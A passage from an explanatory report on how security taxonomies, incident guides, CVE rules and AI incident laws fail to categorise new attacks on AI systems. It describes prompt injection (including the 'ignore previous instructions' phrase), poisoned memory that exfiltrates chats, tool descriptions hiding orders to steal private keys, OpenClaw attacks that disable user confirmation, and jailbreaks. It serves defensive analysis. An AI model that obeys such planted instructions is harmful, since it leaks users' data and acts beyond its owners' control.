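The percentages no longer describe current products, since the rules are four years old and ATT&CK has since grown from 191 to 227 techniques for company networks. More recent evidence suggests the categories are still hard to apply. *Multi-LLM Consensus Framework for Evaluating Banking-Sector NIDS Dataset Coverage of MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) had language models judge which techniques appeared in collections of network traffic. In one collection, the models split two against two on 34 cases, mainly because its labels described whole campaigns instead of individual steps. In two others, they typically disagreed about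 techniques that leave similar traces, such as control traffic and stolen data sent over ordinary web connections. The study excluded 12 techniques, 17.6 percent of its starting list, because the models' judgments did not settle whether they were present. It didn't test vendors' rules, so it can't show whether vendors now agree more than they did in 2022.

### Unseen variants in a covered category

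A rule with the right tag may still detect only some forms of a technique. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) describes a way to measure this that Feffer and her colleagues developed at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense. They divide each technique into *implementations*, ways of carrying it out that differ in what happens on the system. For example, an intruder can schedule a task on a Windows machine with PowerShell, the program schtasks.exe, or an XML file, or by editing the Registry (the system's settings database). A rule that looks for schtasks.exe may miss an intruder who edits the Registry.

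*Implementation coverage* is the share of a technique's known implementations that a team's rules can detect. If a technique has eight known implementations and the rules detect two, the coverage is 2/8. A conventional coverage chart would show the technique in green whether the rules detect two or all eight. Suppose a team has one rule for each of ten techniques, and each rule detects two of its technique's eight implementations. The team's technique coverage for those ten is 100 percent, but its implementation coverage is 20 out of 80, or 25 percent.

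Feffer's team also scores the quality of each rule. A rule that matches a particular filename is easy to evade, because the attacker can rename the file. A rule that matches something the attacker can't avoid doing is harder to evade, but may raise many false alarms if harmless programs do the same thing.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* examined 144 rules that use Windows Security logs, written in the format of Sigma, a public collection that works with many products. The center concluded that a team can't tell from ATT&CK tags alone how deep or how good its coverage is. In a follow-up on Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China, the center found that high technique coverage can hide gaps in implementation coverage.

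This measure is better, but it still depends on a list. The centre compiled its implementations from ATT&CK's recorded examples and from Atomic Red Team, a collection of small attack tests, and used a language model to break them into steps. The eight in Feffer's example are therefore the eight that somebody has identified. If an attacker finds a ninth, a team with 8/8 coverage will still see a perfect score until someone adds it to the catalogue.

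A broad AI category can have a detection rule and still include new attacks that no rule detects. Elastic's coverage page now has a tab for MITRE ATLAS, where LLM Prompt Injection is a single technique. The page counts that technique as covered if one rule for it is enabled. A rule that searches for the phrase "ignore previous instructions" would be enough, even though it would miss the same instruction written in invisible characters or in another language.

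### What a revision does to existing rules

A new edition can add a missing category, but it can also change what existing tags mean. On April 28, 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic in two. Stealth covers ways to avoid notice, such as disguising a file, and Defense Impairment covers ways to disable or break defences, such as turning off security software.

Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains that when MITRE split Defense Evasion, Stealth took over its identifier, TA0005, and Defense Impairment got a new one, TA0112. Some techniques moved to other tactics altogether. MITRE also withdrew the technique Impair Defenses (T1562), merged part of it into a new technique and gave the remaining parts new identifiers.

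Elastic updates the tags on the rules it supplies, but customers have to update their own rules by hand. For each customer rule still tagged Defense Evasion, someone must decide whether the behaviour it detects is mainly hiding or disabling a defence. Until then, a rule with a withdrawn tag may disappear from the coverage page. The rule still works, so the team's measured coverage can fall without any loss of detection.

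Old alerts keep their old tags because each alert stores its own copy. A search for TA0005 can therefore return older alerts about disabled security software and newer alerts about disguised files. A chart of TA0005 alerts over time might show a drop in spring 2026 even if attackers had changed nothing. To compare the two periods, an analyst would have to include both TA0005 and TA0112.

The split can also change which alerts a product groups together. Suppose a machine has alerts for running a malicious program, disguising a file and turning off security software. These alerts covered two tactics under the old tags and cover three under the new ones. If the machine meets the other conditions, Elastic's grouping rule will now raise a high-severity alert for activity that did not trigger it before.

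The maintainers of the Sigma collection retagged their rules in a single update on April 29, the day after MITRE's release. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of how detection rules change over time, warns that this update would disrupt a coverage analysis based on tactic names. The study uses technique identifiers because they usually stay the same when a technique is renamed. That is safer, but it would not have been enough for T1562, which MITRE withdrew. MITRE kept the tactic identifier TA0005 but changed its meaning.

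Products also adopt new versions of ATT&CK at different speeds. In early December 2026, Elastic's newest release still used version 19.2, so customers could not yet select the AI-focused techniques from MITRE's October release as tags. The tactics in Microsoft's general guide to Defender for Cloud alerts are based on version 9.

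## What happens to response and reporting when an incident fits no category?

Security teams usually keep a separate response plan, or playbook, for each common type of incident. When none fits, the team can follow general steps that apply to any incident. Reporting is harder to improvise, because the team has to use a form someone else designed or work out whether the incident meets a legal definition.

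### Plans for particular types

NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, published in 2012 as Special Publication 800-61 Revision 2, was the standard US guidance for 13 years. It lists eight attack vectors, or routes by which an attack arrives: removable media, attrition (brute-force methods such as guessing passwords), web, email, impersonation, improper usage, loss or theft of equipment, and "other". The guide recommended that organisations prepare mainly for the common vectors, because incidents can happen in too many ways to write instructions for each. It also warned that the list was not a definitive classification.

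The guide also recommends a separate containment strategy for each major type of incident. Disconnecting an infected computer may stop malware from spreading, but it does nothing about a stolen laptop. A team that misclassifies an incident may therefore take steps that are sensible for the type it chose but don't address the cause.

The imaginary sales assistant saved a hidden instruction as a note and emailed a price list to an outsider four days later. The company has no plan for poisoned memory, so its response team might use the one for leaked data. The team would block the outside address, work out what the price list revealed and decide whom to tell. But nobody following that plan would look for the note, so the assistant could act on it again the next day.

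A team without a matching plan can still work through the guide's general stages of analysis, containment, eradication and recovery. Here it could switch off the assistant's email tool, copy the assistant's notes and logs before anyone changes them, trace the instruction to the supplier's document, delete the note and search for others like it. This works only if the company kept the logs, and it takes longer than following a prepared plan because the team has to find out during the incident what evidence exists and how to stop the damage.

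The team can decide how urgent the incident is without assigning it a category. Revision 2 bases priority on the incident's effect on the organisation's work, its effect on information, and the difficulty of recovery, all of which a team can judge for an unnamed attack.

### What changed in Revision 3

Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) dropped the list of vectors when they rewrote the guide as Revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*. Their reason was that the details of incident response now change too often, and differ too much between technologies, for one fixed publication to keep up. The new version supersedes the old one (NIST, 2025).

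Revision 3 instead arranges its recommendations under the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. An organisation still has to categorise and prioritise its incidents, but it has to get the categories from elsewhere. It can copy a published list, which is again a closed list, or write its own. Two organisations that write their own categories will find it harder to compare incidents.

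### Guides for AI incidents

OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) starts from the lack of an agreed definition of an AI incident. OWASP notes that no official body had issued one, whereas ordinary security incidents are well understood, in a passage that the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reproduces in a presentation. Mayer Brown divides AI incidents into attacks on AI, misuse of AI or data, and AI that breaks, for example when a model's outputs gradually get worse.

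OWASP's examples range from EchoLeak to an Air Canada chatbot that misled a customer. It then gives diagnostic criteria for each layer of an AI system. These criteria help with unfamiliar attacks because a team can often tell which part of a system is affected before it can identify the type of attack. In the sales assistant's case, the team could start containment once it knew the fault was in the stored notes.

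The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group under the standards body OASIS Open, published its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* in 2025. The framework adapts NIST's incident response stages to AI systems and adds playbooks for particular attacks. The playbooks help most with attacks that are already documented, while the general stages apply to the rest.

The *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in January 2025, covers sharing information rather than repairing systems. It encourages companies to voluntarily tell CISA about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and provides checklists of what to include. A company can describe an attack in plain words even if it has no name for it.

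All three guides leave each organisation to choose its own ticketing categories. Microsoft warns that a ticketing system without categories for AI harms, such as dangerous instructions or content that targets particular groups, will file these incidents under "other" and lose information. It also points out that severity is hard to reduce to a number. A wrong answer about medicine is more serious than the same kind of error in a trivia quiz, so responders need to know who relied on the answer. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) also discusses AI incidents that existing playbooks don't fit.

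### "Other / Unknown" in US federal reports

The best available count of unsorted incidents comes from the US government. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), agencies report security incidents to CISA and assign each one an attack vector. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) publishes the totals in tables that combine "Other" and "Unknown" in one row. The fiscal years below end on September 30.

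| Fiscal year | Other or unknown | All incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 11,802 | 30,899 | 38% |
| 2017 | 10,825 | 35,277 | 31% |
| 2018 | 8,285 | 31,107 | 27% |
| 2019 | 7,240 | 28,581 | 25% |
| 2020 | 10,102 | 30,819 | 33% |
| 2021 | 14,805 | 32,509 | 46% |
| 2022 | 11,144 | 29,319 | 38% |
| 2023 | 5,687 | 32,211 | 18% |

The 2016 figures come from OMB's *Federal Cybersecurity Risk Determination Report and Action Plan* (2018). The 2019 figures come from a secondary source, GovWin's *OMB Cybersecurity Metrics Show Agencies Struggle to Report Effectively*. The rest come from OMB's annual reports.

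The official figures are not always consistent. The text of OMB's *FISMA FY 2021 Annual Report to Congress* (2022) gives 14,014 unsorted incidents for 2021, or about 43 percent, but that number covers only the largest agencies. The table's government-wide count is 14,805, which includes 791 of the 1,161 incidents at smaller agencies (68 percent).

OMB's *FY22 FISMA Report* (2023) first classified 12,489 of 2022's 30,659 incidents as "Other / Unknown". OMB corrected the figures a year later, removing 1,345 incidents from that category and 1,340 from the total, so nearly all the net change was in "Other / Unknown".

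### Cause not found, or no category

OMB's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2024) uses one row for attacks whose method fits no other vector and attacks whose cause "is unidentified". More investigation may show an agency how malware got onto a laptop, but it won't supply a vector for an attack the agency already fully understands.

CISA's notification guidelines offer "unknown" and "other" as separate choices. They allow "unknown" in a first report because the agency can update it later. OMB combines the two, so its figures don't show how many attacks lacked a category. In 2023 that number could have been anywhere from zero to 5,687.

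Most of these incidents probably lacked a known cause. Agencies must report any event that they have investigated for 72 hours without finding its root cause or deciding whether it was malicious, so the count includes unexplained events. OMB has usually read the figures this way. In 2018 it wrote that agencies "could not identify the method of attack" in the 11,802 incidents, and blamed this on a lack of timely information about attackers' methods. A year later, OMB's *FISMA FY 2018 Annual Report to Congress* (2019) described the whole row as incidents without an identified vector, although its definition also covers attacks that fit none of the listed vectors.

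By 2021 OMB was treating the problem partly as one of record-keeping. It called for "additional rigor" in choosing vectors and for agencies to update their first reports once they knew more, and it repeated the criticism the following year. An agency that found the cause in its second week but never corrected its report would still have added to the count.

One of OMB's remedies in 2018 was another taxonomy, the Cyber Threat Framework, which describes attackers' objectives and actions in a standard form. The share of unsorted incidents fell slightly in 2019, from 27 to 25 percent, but rose in each of the next two years. The annual totals can't show whether the framework had any effect.

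OMB credits the sharp fall in unsorted incidents in 2023 to agencies' better detection and categorisation. These incidents fell by 5,457 while email and phishing incidents rose by 3,187, as one would expect if agencies had started to label phishing correctly. But total incidents also rose by 2,892, so some of the additional phishing incidents may have been new.

Each agency's inspector general, or an outside auditor, rates its security programme every year, and in 2023 the ratings for incident detection and analysis declined. These ratings assess how mature an agency's processes are, and an agency can choose vectors more carefully without improving those processes. Even so, the lower ratings make it harder to attribute the whole fall to better detection.

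### What the federal count leaves out

Even a perfect count of incidents reported as "other" would miss many unlisted attacks. The federal attack vectors mostly describe how an attack arrives, and an entirely new kind of attack can arrive by email. If the supplier had emailed the document that poisoned the sales assistant's memory, a federal agency could have correctly reported the incident as "Email/Phishing". EchoLeak also began with an email and would fit the same category. The 5,687 incidents are therefore not an upper limit on unlisted attacks.

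Agencies also rarely use the category for combined attacks, so including it on a form doesn't ensure that people will choose it. OMB counted 92 incidents with multiple vectors in 2023, or 0.3 percent of the total.

Agencies and CISA still set priorities for incidents with no named vector. In 2023 only 229 incidents lacked enough information for a priority level, so at least 5,400 of those without a named vector must have been given a priority level. This supports NIST's advice to judge urgency by effect. Most of these judgments were also easy, since about 98 percent of all incidents that year fell into the two lowest levels, which cover unsubstantiated or inconsequential events.

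The rules for major incidents also depend on consequences. The Department of the Interior reported one in 2023 after an authorised developer changed a security policy and accidentally let some personnel staff see other agencies' employee records. The error may have affected about 147,000 people. There was no attacker, and therefore no attack method, but the scale of the exposure still made the incident reportable.

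### Which AI flaws receive a CVE identifier

An attack often exploits a flaw in a product, and whoever reports the flaw can request a CVE identifier for it. A CVE entry doesn't have to state a type, so the flaw can get an identifier even if no taxonomy lists the attack. The organisations that assign identifiers, usually the makers of the affected products, only have to decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability and whether it is separate from others.

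The CVE Program's rules define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. They forbid assigners from using the type of technology as the only basis for deciding whether to assign a CVE ID, and list AI as an example. A flaw in an AI product therefore qualifies on the same terms as a flaw in any other product.

Flaws in the ordinary software around a model fit these rules well. CVE-2023-29374 covers a component of LangChain, a toolkit for building language-model applications, that turned mathematical questions into Python code and ran it. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the component run other code. EchoLeak received CVE-2025-32711, even though Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and customers had nothing to install. In both cases someone could name the product, the harm and the repair.

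A jailbreak of the model itself fits the CVE system less well. If a user persuades a chatbot to write instructions for a weapon, nobody has necessarily read private data, altered a system or interrupted a service. The flaw is also hard to define. CVE assigners count two flaws separately if a developer could fix one without the other, but retraining a model may stop some versions of a jailbreak and not others. If the same wording works on eight companies' models, the cause may lie in how all the models learn, which no single company could fix alone.

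Companies often send reports that fit no category to another channel. When OpenAI opened its bug bounty programme in 2023, it excluded model safety problems because they were not separate bugs it could fix directly, and asked people to report them through a different form. Google's AI bounty programme, opened in 2025, also excludes jailbreaks and directs users to the feedback tools in its products. Companies can use these reports to improve their models, but outsiders may have no public record to cite.

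Someone reporting an incident that fits no category can go to the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes notes on flaws that affect several vendors. In April 2025 it published a note on two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' chatbots. Reporters can also submit the incident to the public AI Incident Database or share it with MITRE for use in ATLAS. These records can warn other people, but scanners and patching systems mostly look for CVE identifiers.

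The lack of an identifier can also remove a legal deadline for fixing a flaw. According to OMB, a directive has required federal agencies since November 2021 to fix flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities by set dates. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE identifier, there is evidence that attackers have used it, and a clear remedy exists. A jailbreak in wide use could lack both an identifier and a clear remedy, which would keep it out of the catalogue.

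### Three laws and one unlisted attack

Laws on AI incidents can also contain closed lists, because a company has to report only what the definition covers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four things:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its learned parameters), or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
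2. harm from a catastrophic risk, a term that requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds;
3. "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
4. a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

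The developer has 15 days from discovery to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a broader term, "safety incident". It covered a model acting without a user's request, failures of important controls, and unauthorised use, if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from specified causes. Later amendments brought the act close to California's law and adopted the term "critical safety incident". The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report.

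The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results: death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment. For high-risk systems, the general reporting deadline is 15 days, but it is 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure.

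To compare the definitions, imagine an AI assistant, running on a frontier model, that ranks emergency calls. An attacker hides an instruction in a message to the emergency service, and the assistant saves it as a note. Days later, the note makes the assistant rank calls about chest pain as low priority, an ambulance arrives late, and a caller dies. Assume that no taxonomy has a category for poisoned memory, and that every provision discussed here applies.

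The first item on California's list doesn't apply because the attacker never touched the model's weights. One death is too few for the second, and the fourth requires the assistant to have deceived its developer, which it did not. The case therefore depends on the third, "loss of control", which the law doesn't define. The developer could argue that the model was following text in its memory and that staff could have switched it off at any time. The state could reply that an attacker was directing the model and nobody responsible for it knew. New York's amended wording leads to much the same argument.

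The answer is clearer in the EU, where systems that prioritise emergency calls are high-risk. This system indirectly led to a death. The provider has to establish a link between the system and the death, or a reasonable likelihood of one, but doesn't have to name the attack. The provider may not know about the note when it files its first report.

The results change if a dispatcher notices the wrong ranking and sends the ambulance in time:

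| Definition | The caller dies | The dispatcher prevents harm |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Depends on "loss of control" | Not reportable |
| New York's amended RAISE Act | Depends on "loss of control" | Not reportable |
| New York's original bill | Depends on evidence of wider risk | Depends on evidence of wider risk |
| EU AI Act | Reportable | Probably not reportable |

Only New York's original bill could clearly have covered the prevented error, and only if the developer saw evidence that the same attack could cause harm on a far larger scale. The EU's definition works well for unlisted attacks because it depends on results, not methods, but it usually applies only after harm has occurred. A regulator that relies on these reports could therefore miss early, harmless cases of a new attack, when a warning would help other companies most. Separate laws on data breaches or critical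 infrastructure may still require a report.

The EU code of practice that developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights. This partly fills a gap by covering some security failures before they injure anyone, but reporting still depends on recognising a named kind of event.

### Why legislators close the list

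Closed definitions give companies notice of what the law requires. This matters because a missed report can bring a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation in both California and New York. US courts can refuse to enforce penalties if a company could not have known that a rule covered its conduct. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside sanctions against two television networks because the FCC had not given fair notice that brief swearing or nudity would break its indecency rules. Companies could bring a similar challenge against a duty to report "any other serious AI incident".

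Certainty also makes deadlines workable. A company with 72 hours to report has to know which incidents start that period. Staff can check whether someone died or whether model weights left the company's control, but they would find it much harder to agree on whether an odd output was important. Enforcement requires the same certainty, because a state that sues over a missing report has to prove that the company had to report the incident.

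A broader reporting duty produces many minor reports, as the federal figures show. Agencies must report events they can't explain after 72 hours, and they send CISA about 30,000 incidents a year, nearly all of them minor. Agencies can accept that burden because they report within the same government and aren't fined for each mistake. A private developer threatened with penalties might report everything to be safe, or ask its lawyers to find reasons to report nothing.

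These arguments support having a closed list more than they support the particular items on it. California's law lists only four items, but one of them, "loss of control", leaves a developer largely unsure whether the emergency-call case counts. The EU's list is also closed, but it includes death, which is easy to recognise whatever method caused it. Lawmakers can therefore tell developers what to report without predicting every attack, although they still have to decide which near misses are worth reporting.

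California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The review does not have to cover "critical safety incident". Members of the public can also report to the Office of Emergency Services, but the reporting system is for critical safety incidents as the law defines them.

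## Which attacks on AI systems had no category when they appeared?

Several well-known attacks on AI systems were public for months or years before a major taxonomy described them. The delay often made little difference to defenders, because either they already knew the remedy or nobody had a good one. Poisoned memory is an exception. OpenAI did not treat the first report as a security flaw, and fixed part of the problem only after a second demonstration.

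### Prompt injection, 2022 and 2023

In September 2022, users of applications built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, found they could make an application abandon its task by telling it to ignore its earlier instructions. The programmer Simon Willison named this prompt injection, after SQL injection. Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble had privately reported the flaw to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection". In February 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect prompt injection, in which the instruction is in a web page or document that the application reads.

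Both names refer to older attacks in which input becomes part of a command. The comparison describes the attack fairly but is misleading about the remedy. A developer can prevent most SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, and MITRE's *CWE-1427* explains that the model often cannot tell which instructions are malicious.

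OWASP's first list for language-model applications covered both forms of prompt injection in August 2023. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) lists October 25 of that year as the creation date for both entries. Until then, people could classify a flaw by what it did to ordinary software. For example, the LangChain component that ran injected text as Python code could get a CVE identifier as a code-execution flaw.

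The missing entry probably changed little, because the attack's name spread without one and defenders had no reliable fix to apply. Adding an entry didn't supply a fix either. MITRE's catalogue of defences, D3FEND, connects attacks with defences through digital objects it calls artifacts, but its page for indirect injection, *Indirect*, lists none.

### Stolen model access, 2024

In May 2024, the security company Sysdig described attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to run language models at the victims' expense. Sysdig called this LLMjacking. The attackers' tools checked which models each set of credentials could reach across ten providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral.

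Categories for attacks on models fit this attack poorly because the attackers don't manipulate the model. It answers normally, but the customer whose credentials were stolen is billed for the use. OWASP's entry on excessive use, Unbounded Consumption, covers the charges but not the theft. ATLAS divides the attack into steps. Unsecured Credentials, added in October 2023, covers finding the credentials. Cloud Service Discovery, added in April 2025, covers the search for usable models and now cites Sysdig's report.

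The lack of a single category probably did defenders little harm. A sudden rise in a cloud bill is noticeable whatever the attack is called. Defenders can also respond as they would to any stolen cloud account, by cancelling the credentials, finding out how they leaked, and limiting spending.

### Poisoned memory, 2024

Also in May 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page or document could plant false memories in ChatGPT, which influenced later conversations. OpenAI closed his report as a safety issue, not a security vulnerability. Rehberger then demonstrated that a planted memory could make ChatGPT's Mac application send the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to his server. In September, OpenAI released a partial fix that blocked the route used to send out the data, but untrusted content could still plant memories.

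The choice of category seems to have mattered here. OpenAI had to decide whether the report was about safety or security, and a false memory looks much like an ordinary wrong answer until someone uses it to steal data. If OpenAI had recognised persistent manipulation as a kind of attack, the first report might have reached the engineers who handled the second. An entry in OWASP's list might not have been enough, since OpenAI was applying its own rules for bug reports.

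Rehberger planted memories in Google's Gemini in February 2025. ATLAS added AI Agent Context Poisoning that September, with one form for memory and another for a single long conversation. In the second form, one malicious message in a shared chat channel can change how an agent answers everyone there. The technique was among the first 14 agent-focused techniques and sub-techniques that Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, helped MITRE write. OWASP's agentic list followed in the week ending December 12, according to Tenable (2025).

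### Poisoned tool descriptions and EchoLeak, 2025

An agent usually learns what a tool does from a text description written by the tool's maker. In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed that this text can contain hidden instructions. In one example, the description of a tool for adding two numbers included instructions to read the user's private keys and pass them along. The user saw only a simple request to run the tool.

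An analyst could have called this prompt injection, because of how the text affects the agent, or a supply-chain attack, because of how the tool reaches the user. A team worried about supply chains might scan the tool's code for malware, while a team worried about injection might filter users' messages and incoming documents. Either team could overlook the tool's description. Defenders could plausibly have been misled this way because the attack had no category, but the demonstration doesn't establish that they were.

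ATLAS has had a technique for misusing a model's tools since October 2023. MITRE renamed it from LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation in September 2025. It covers getting an agent to use its tools, but not tampering with a tool's description. By July 2026, ATLAS had a separate technique for that, AI Agent Tool Poisoning. Poisoning one tool can also change where a different, legitimate tool sends its data. OWASP's agentic list covers poisoned descriptions within broader entries on tools and supply chains.

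The first ATLAS update of 2026 had already added a technique with a similar name, AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning. Zenity describes it as placing malicious content where an agent will later retrieve it. An analyst who confuses the two techniques might clean up the data and leave the malicious tool installed.

Researchers at the security company Aim Security found EchoLeak, which was disclosed in June 2025, and coined the term "LLM scope violation" to describe it. The term refers to an attack in which untrusted text from outside an organisation leads a model to use private data that it can access. Microsoft described the flaw as "AI command injection", close to the name Cefalu had used three years earlier.

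EchoLeak was a new combination of techniques, and ATLAS already listed the main ones. It had included indirect injection since 2023. Retrieval Content Crafting, added in March 2025, covers writing text so that a user's query will retrieve it. LLM Response Rendering, added that April, covers hiding private data in an image's address, which the user's software sends out when it loads the image. The finders' term may help designers think about which data a model should be able to combine with untrusted text, but Microsoft could fix the flaw without it.

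### The OpenClaw investigation, 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can act across a user's systems without continuous human oversight. MITRE (2026) published a report on February 9 about four attacks from the previous 15 days. Three of them resemble older attacks closely, and the fourth does so in part:

| Date | What happened | Closest older method |
|---|---|---|
| January 25 | A researcher found hundreds of control interfaces open to the internet, read stored credentials, and gained full control inside the agent's container (an isolated environment) by chatting with it | Attack on an unprotected administration page |
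| January 26 | Researchers shared a skill, an add-on for the agent, with a hidden prompt that could run code on the user's system | Malicious software package |
| February 1 | A malicious link changed the agent's settings, which let an attacker turn off user confirmation and run commands on the host machine | Cross-site request forgery, in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send an unwanted request |
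| February 3 | A web page made the agent add lasting instructions to its future system prompts, and an attacker could then send it new commands | Backdoor, delivered by indirect prompt injection |

MITRE reported seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", but it also found that all the techniques had been demonstrated or used elsewhere. The seven are therefore better read as additions to a catalogue than as new inventions. MITRE's table doesn't show which seven are new, and at least seven other techniques in it already had ATLAS entries by the end of September 2025, including context poisoning, changes to an agent's configuration, and the theft of data through an agent's tools.

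Defenders could deal with much of this under existing categories. The flaw behind the one-click attack received CVE-2026-25253, and the security firm Conscia reports that version 2026.1.29 fixed it. The version number appears to be a date, which would mean the fix came out before MITRE's report. Conscia also reports that researchers found 341 malicious skills in the public registry, or 12 percent of the total, and that later scans found more than 800. The original 341 mainly delivered Atomic macOS Stealer, a known program for stealing data. A security product that recognised the program could block it even if nobody had a category for malicious skills.

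The attack of February 3 is harder to handle with older plans, because blocking the web page would leave the planted instructions in place. The current version of ATLAS had a category for this attack, but a team that had copied the list into its ticketing system a year earlier would not have seen it. MITRE had also named three other techniques (malicious links, escape from the container, and changes to the agent's configuration) but listed their mitigations as "still under investigation".

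### How long the lists took

The table shows each listing lag in months. A blank means the list has no entry specific to the attack, although a broader entry may cover it. The CWE column goes up to version 4.20, released in April 2026.

| Attack | First public demonstration | OWASP top-ten lists | ATLAS | CWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | September 2022 | August 2023 (11) | October 2023 (13) | November 2024 (26) |
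| Indirect prompt injection | February 2023 | August 2023 (6) | October 2023 (8) | |
| Theft of model access | May 2024 | | | |
| Poisoned memory | May 2024 | December 2025 (19) | September 2025 (16) | |
| Poisoned tool descriptions | April 2025 | | By July 2026 (at most 15) | |

The table leaves out EchoLeak and the OpenClaw attacks because each combined several techniques. It also leaves out OWASP's longer guides, which can describe a threat before it reaches a top-ten list.

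The dates are approximate. For example, MITRE's release notes include one form of prompt injection, in which a user's action or a system event triggers the hidden instruction, among the techniques added in September 2025, but its data file gives the entry a creation date of November 4. An error of about a month would not change the order of the lists for direct prompt injection, but it could matter for shorter lags.

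An OWASP entry can describe a risk in general terms, but a CWE entry has to identify the product flaw that makes the attack possible, which takes longer. The CWE entry came more than two years after the attack was named.

### CWE's entries for AI weaknesses

MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* listed four entries in April 2026:

- **CWE-1039** covers recognition systems that fail to handle inputs altered to deceive them, such as a doctored image.
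- **CWE-1426**, from July 2024, covers products that don't properly check what a generative model produces.
- **CWE-1427**, from November 2024, covers products that build prompts in a way that lets outside text pass for the developer's instructions.
- **CWE-1434**, which MITRE released in September 2025, covers model settings that produce too many wrong or unexpected outputs.

A working group wrote CWE-1426 in June and July 2024 and published it quickly, intending to add to it later. MITRE's *CWE-1426* discourages people from assigning it to real vulnerabilities, because the entry may change and is easy to misinterpret. The first official advice, given in that entry, was to classify most cases of prompt injection under an older category, ordinary command injection (CWE-77).

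CWE-1427 came four months later, and analysts may assign it to real vulnerabilities. MITRE placed it under CWE-77, command injection, so an analyst who still chooses the broader entry is imprecise but not wrong. But MITRE warns that a different weakness may apply if the main problem is a jailbreak or a prompt built from an untrusted outside source, as can happen in indirect injection.

The advice in CWE-1427 is more useful for some applications than others. MITRE rates cleaning user input as highly effective, and illustrates it with a chatbot that compares two CWE entries. An attacker types an extra instruction after one of the entry numbers, and the chatbot writes a pirate poem. The developer fixes the flaw by accepting only "CWE-" followed by digits. This works because the chatbot needs nothing else from the user. An assistant that summarises emails has to accept almost any text, so its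 developer can't use the same rule.

Few vulnerability records use either entry. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists 19 CVE records under CWE-1427, the latest from August 2026. One, published in February 2025, describes a GitLab flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (a project ticket). Nineteen is a poor estimate of how many such flaws exist, because an analyst who followed the advice in CWE-1426 would have filed most of them as command injection.

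The August 2026 record concerns Strands Agents Tools, which Amazon publishes for AI agents. One of the tools runs commands on a computer, and a prompt injection could bypass its consent step.

A similar flaw in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code got different labels nine months earlier. It let an attacker bypass a security feature, and its GCVE record uses CWE-1426, despite MITRE's advice, and a general entry for failed protection mechanisms. In both cases an AI component got past a safeguard, but a search for CWE-1427 would find only the Amazon flaw. As with the untyped Subversion flaw, the inconsistency matters mainly to people who count flaws.

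### Old methods through a new channel

CWE's records support the view that many attacks on AI systems are familiar methods that reach their target in a new way. In April 2026, MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* listed 17 weaknesses that are unique to AI products or common in them. Thirteen are general software flaws, such as running a program with more privileges than it needs. MITRE lists "Excessive Agency" as another name for that flaw, while OWASP gives it a separate entry in its AI list.

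MITRE also observes that many prompt injection flaws work like second-order SQL injection, in which harmful text is stored and later becomes part of a command when another program retrieves it. With a language model, the text passes through the model on its way to the vulnerable program. The developer can fix that program in the usual way, by not letting it run unchecked input, regardless of what the model does.

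Vendors have a commercial reason to emphasise novelty. Zenity contributed a technique called AI Agent Clickbait to ATLAS and describes it as a class of attack absent from traditional security models. In its hypothetical example, hidden instructions on a web page lead an agent to download a file and process it with an internal tool. That is also indirect prompt injection, which ATLAS had listed for more than two years. The separate entry may still help people who build browsing agents, since it also covers misleading buttons and links.

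MITRE sometimes widens an existing technique instead of adding a new one. In the July 2026 edition of ATLAS, Masquerading includes claiming the name of a deleted model on a site such as Hugging Face. A system that still requests the model by that name may then download the attacker's version. A new technique would have added little because this kind of deception is old.

The sceptical view is strongest when the old remedy still works, as it does for stolen model access, exposed OpenClaw interfaces and malicious skills that install known malware. The old remedy works less well for indirect injection, which has no reliable fix, and for poisoned memory, where a team that treats the attack as ordinary injection may end its response too early. A new category is most useful in such cases, provided the response plan changes too.

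### Attacks carried out with AI

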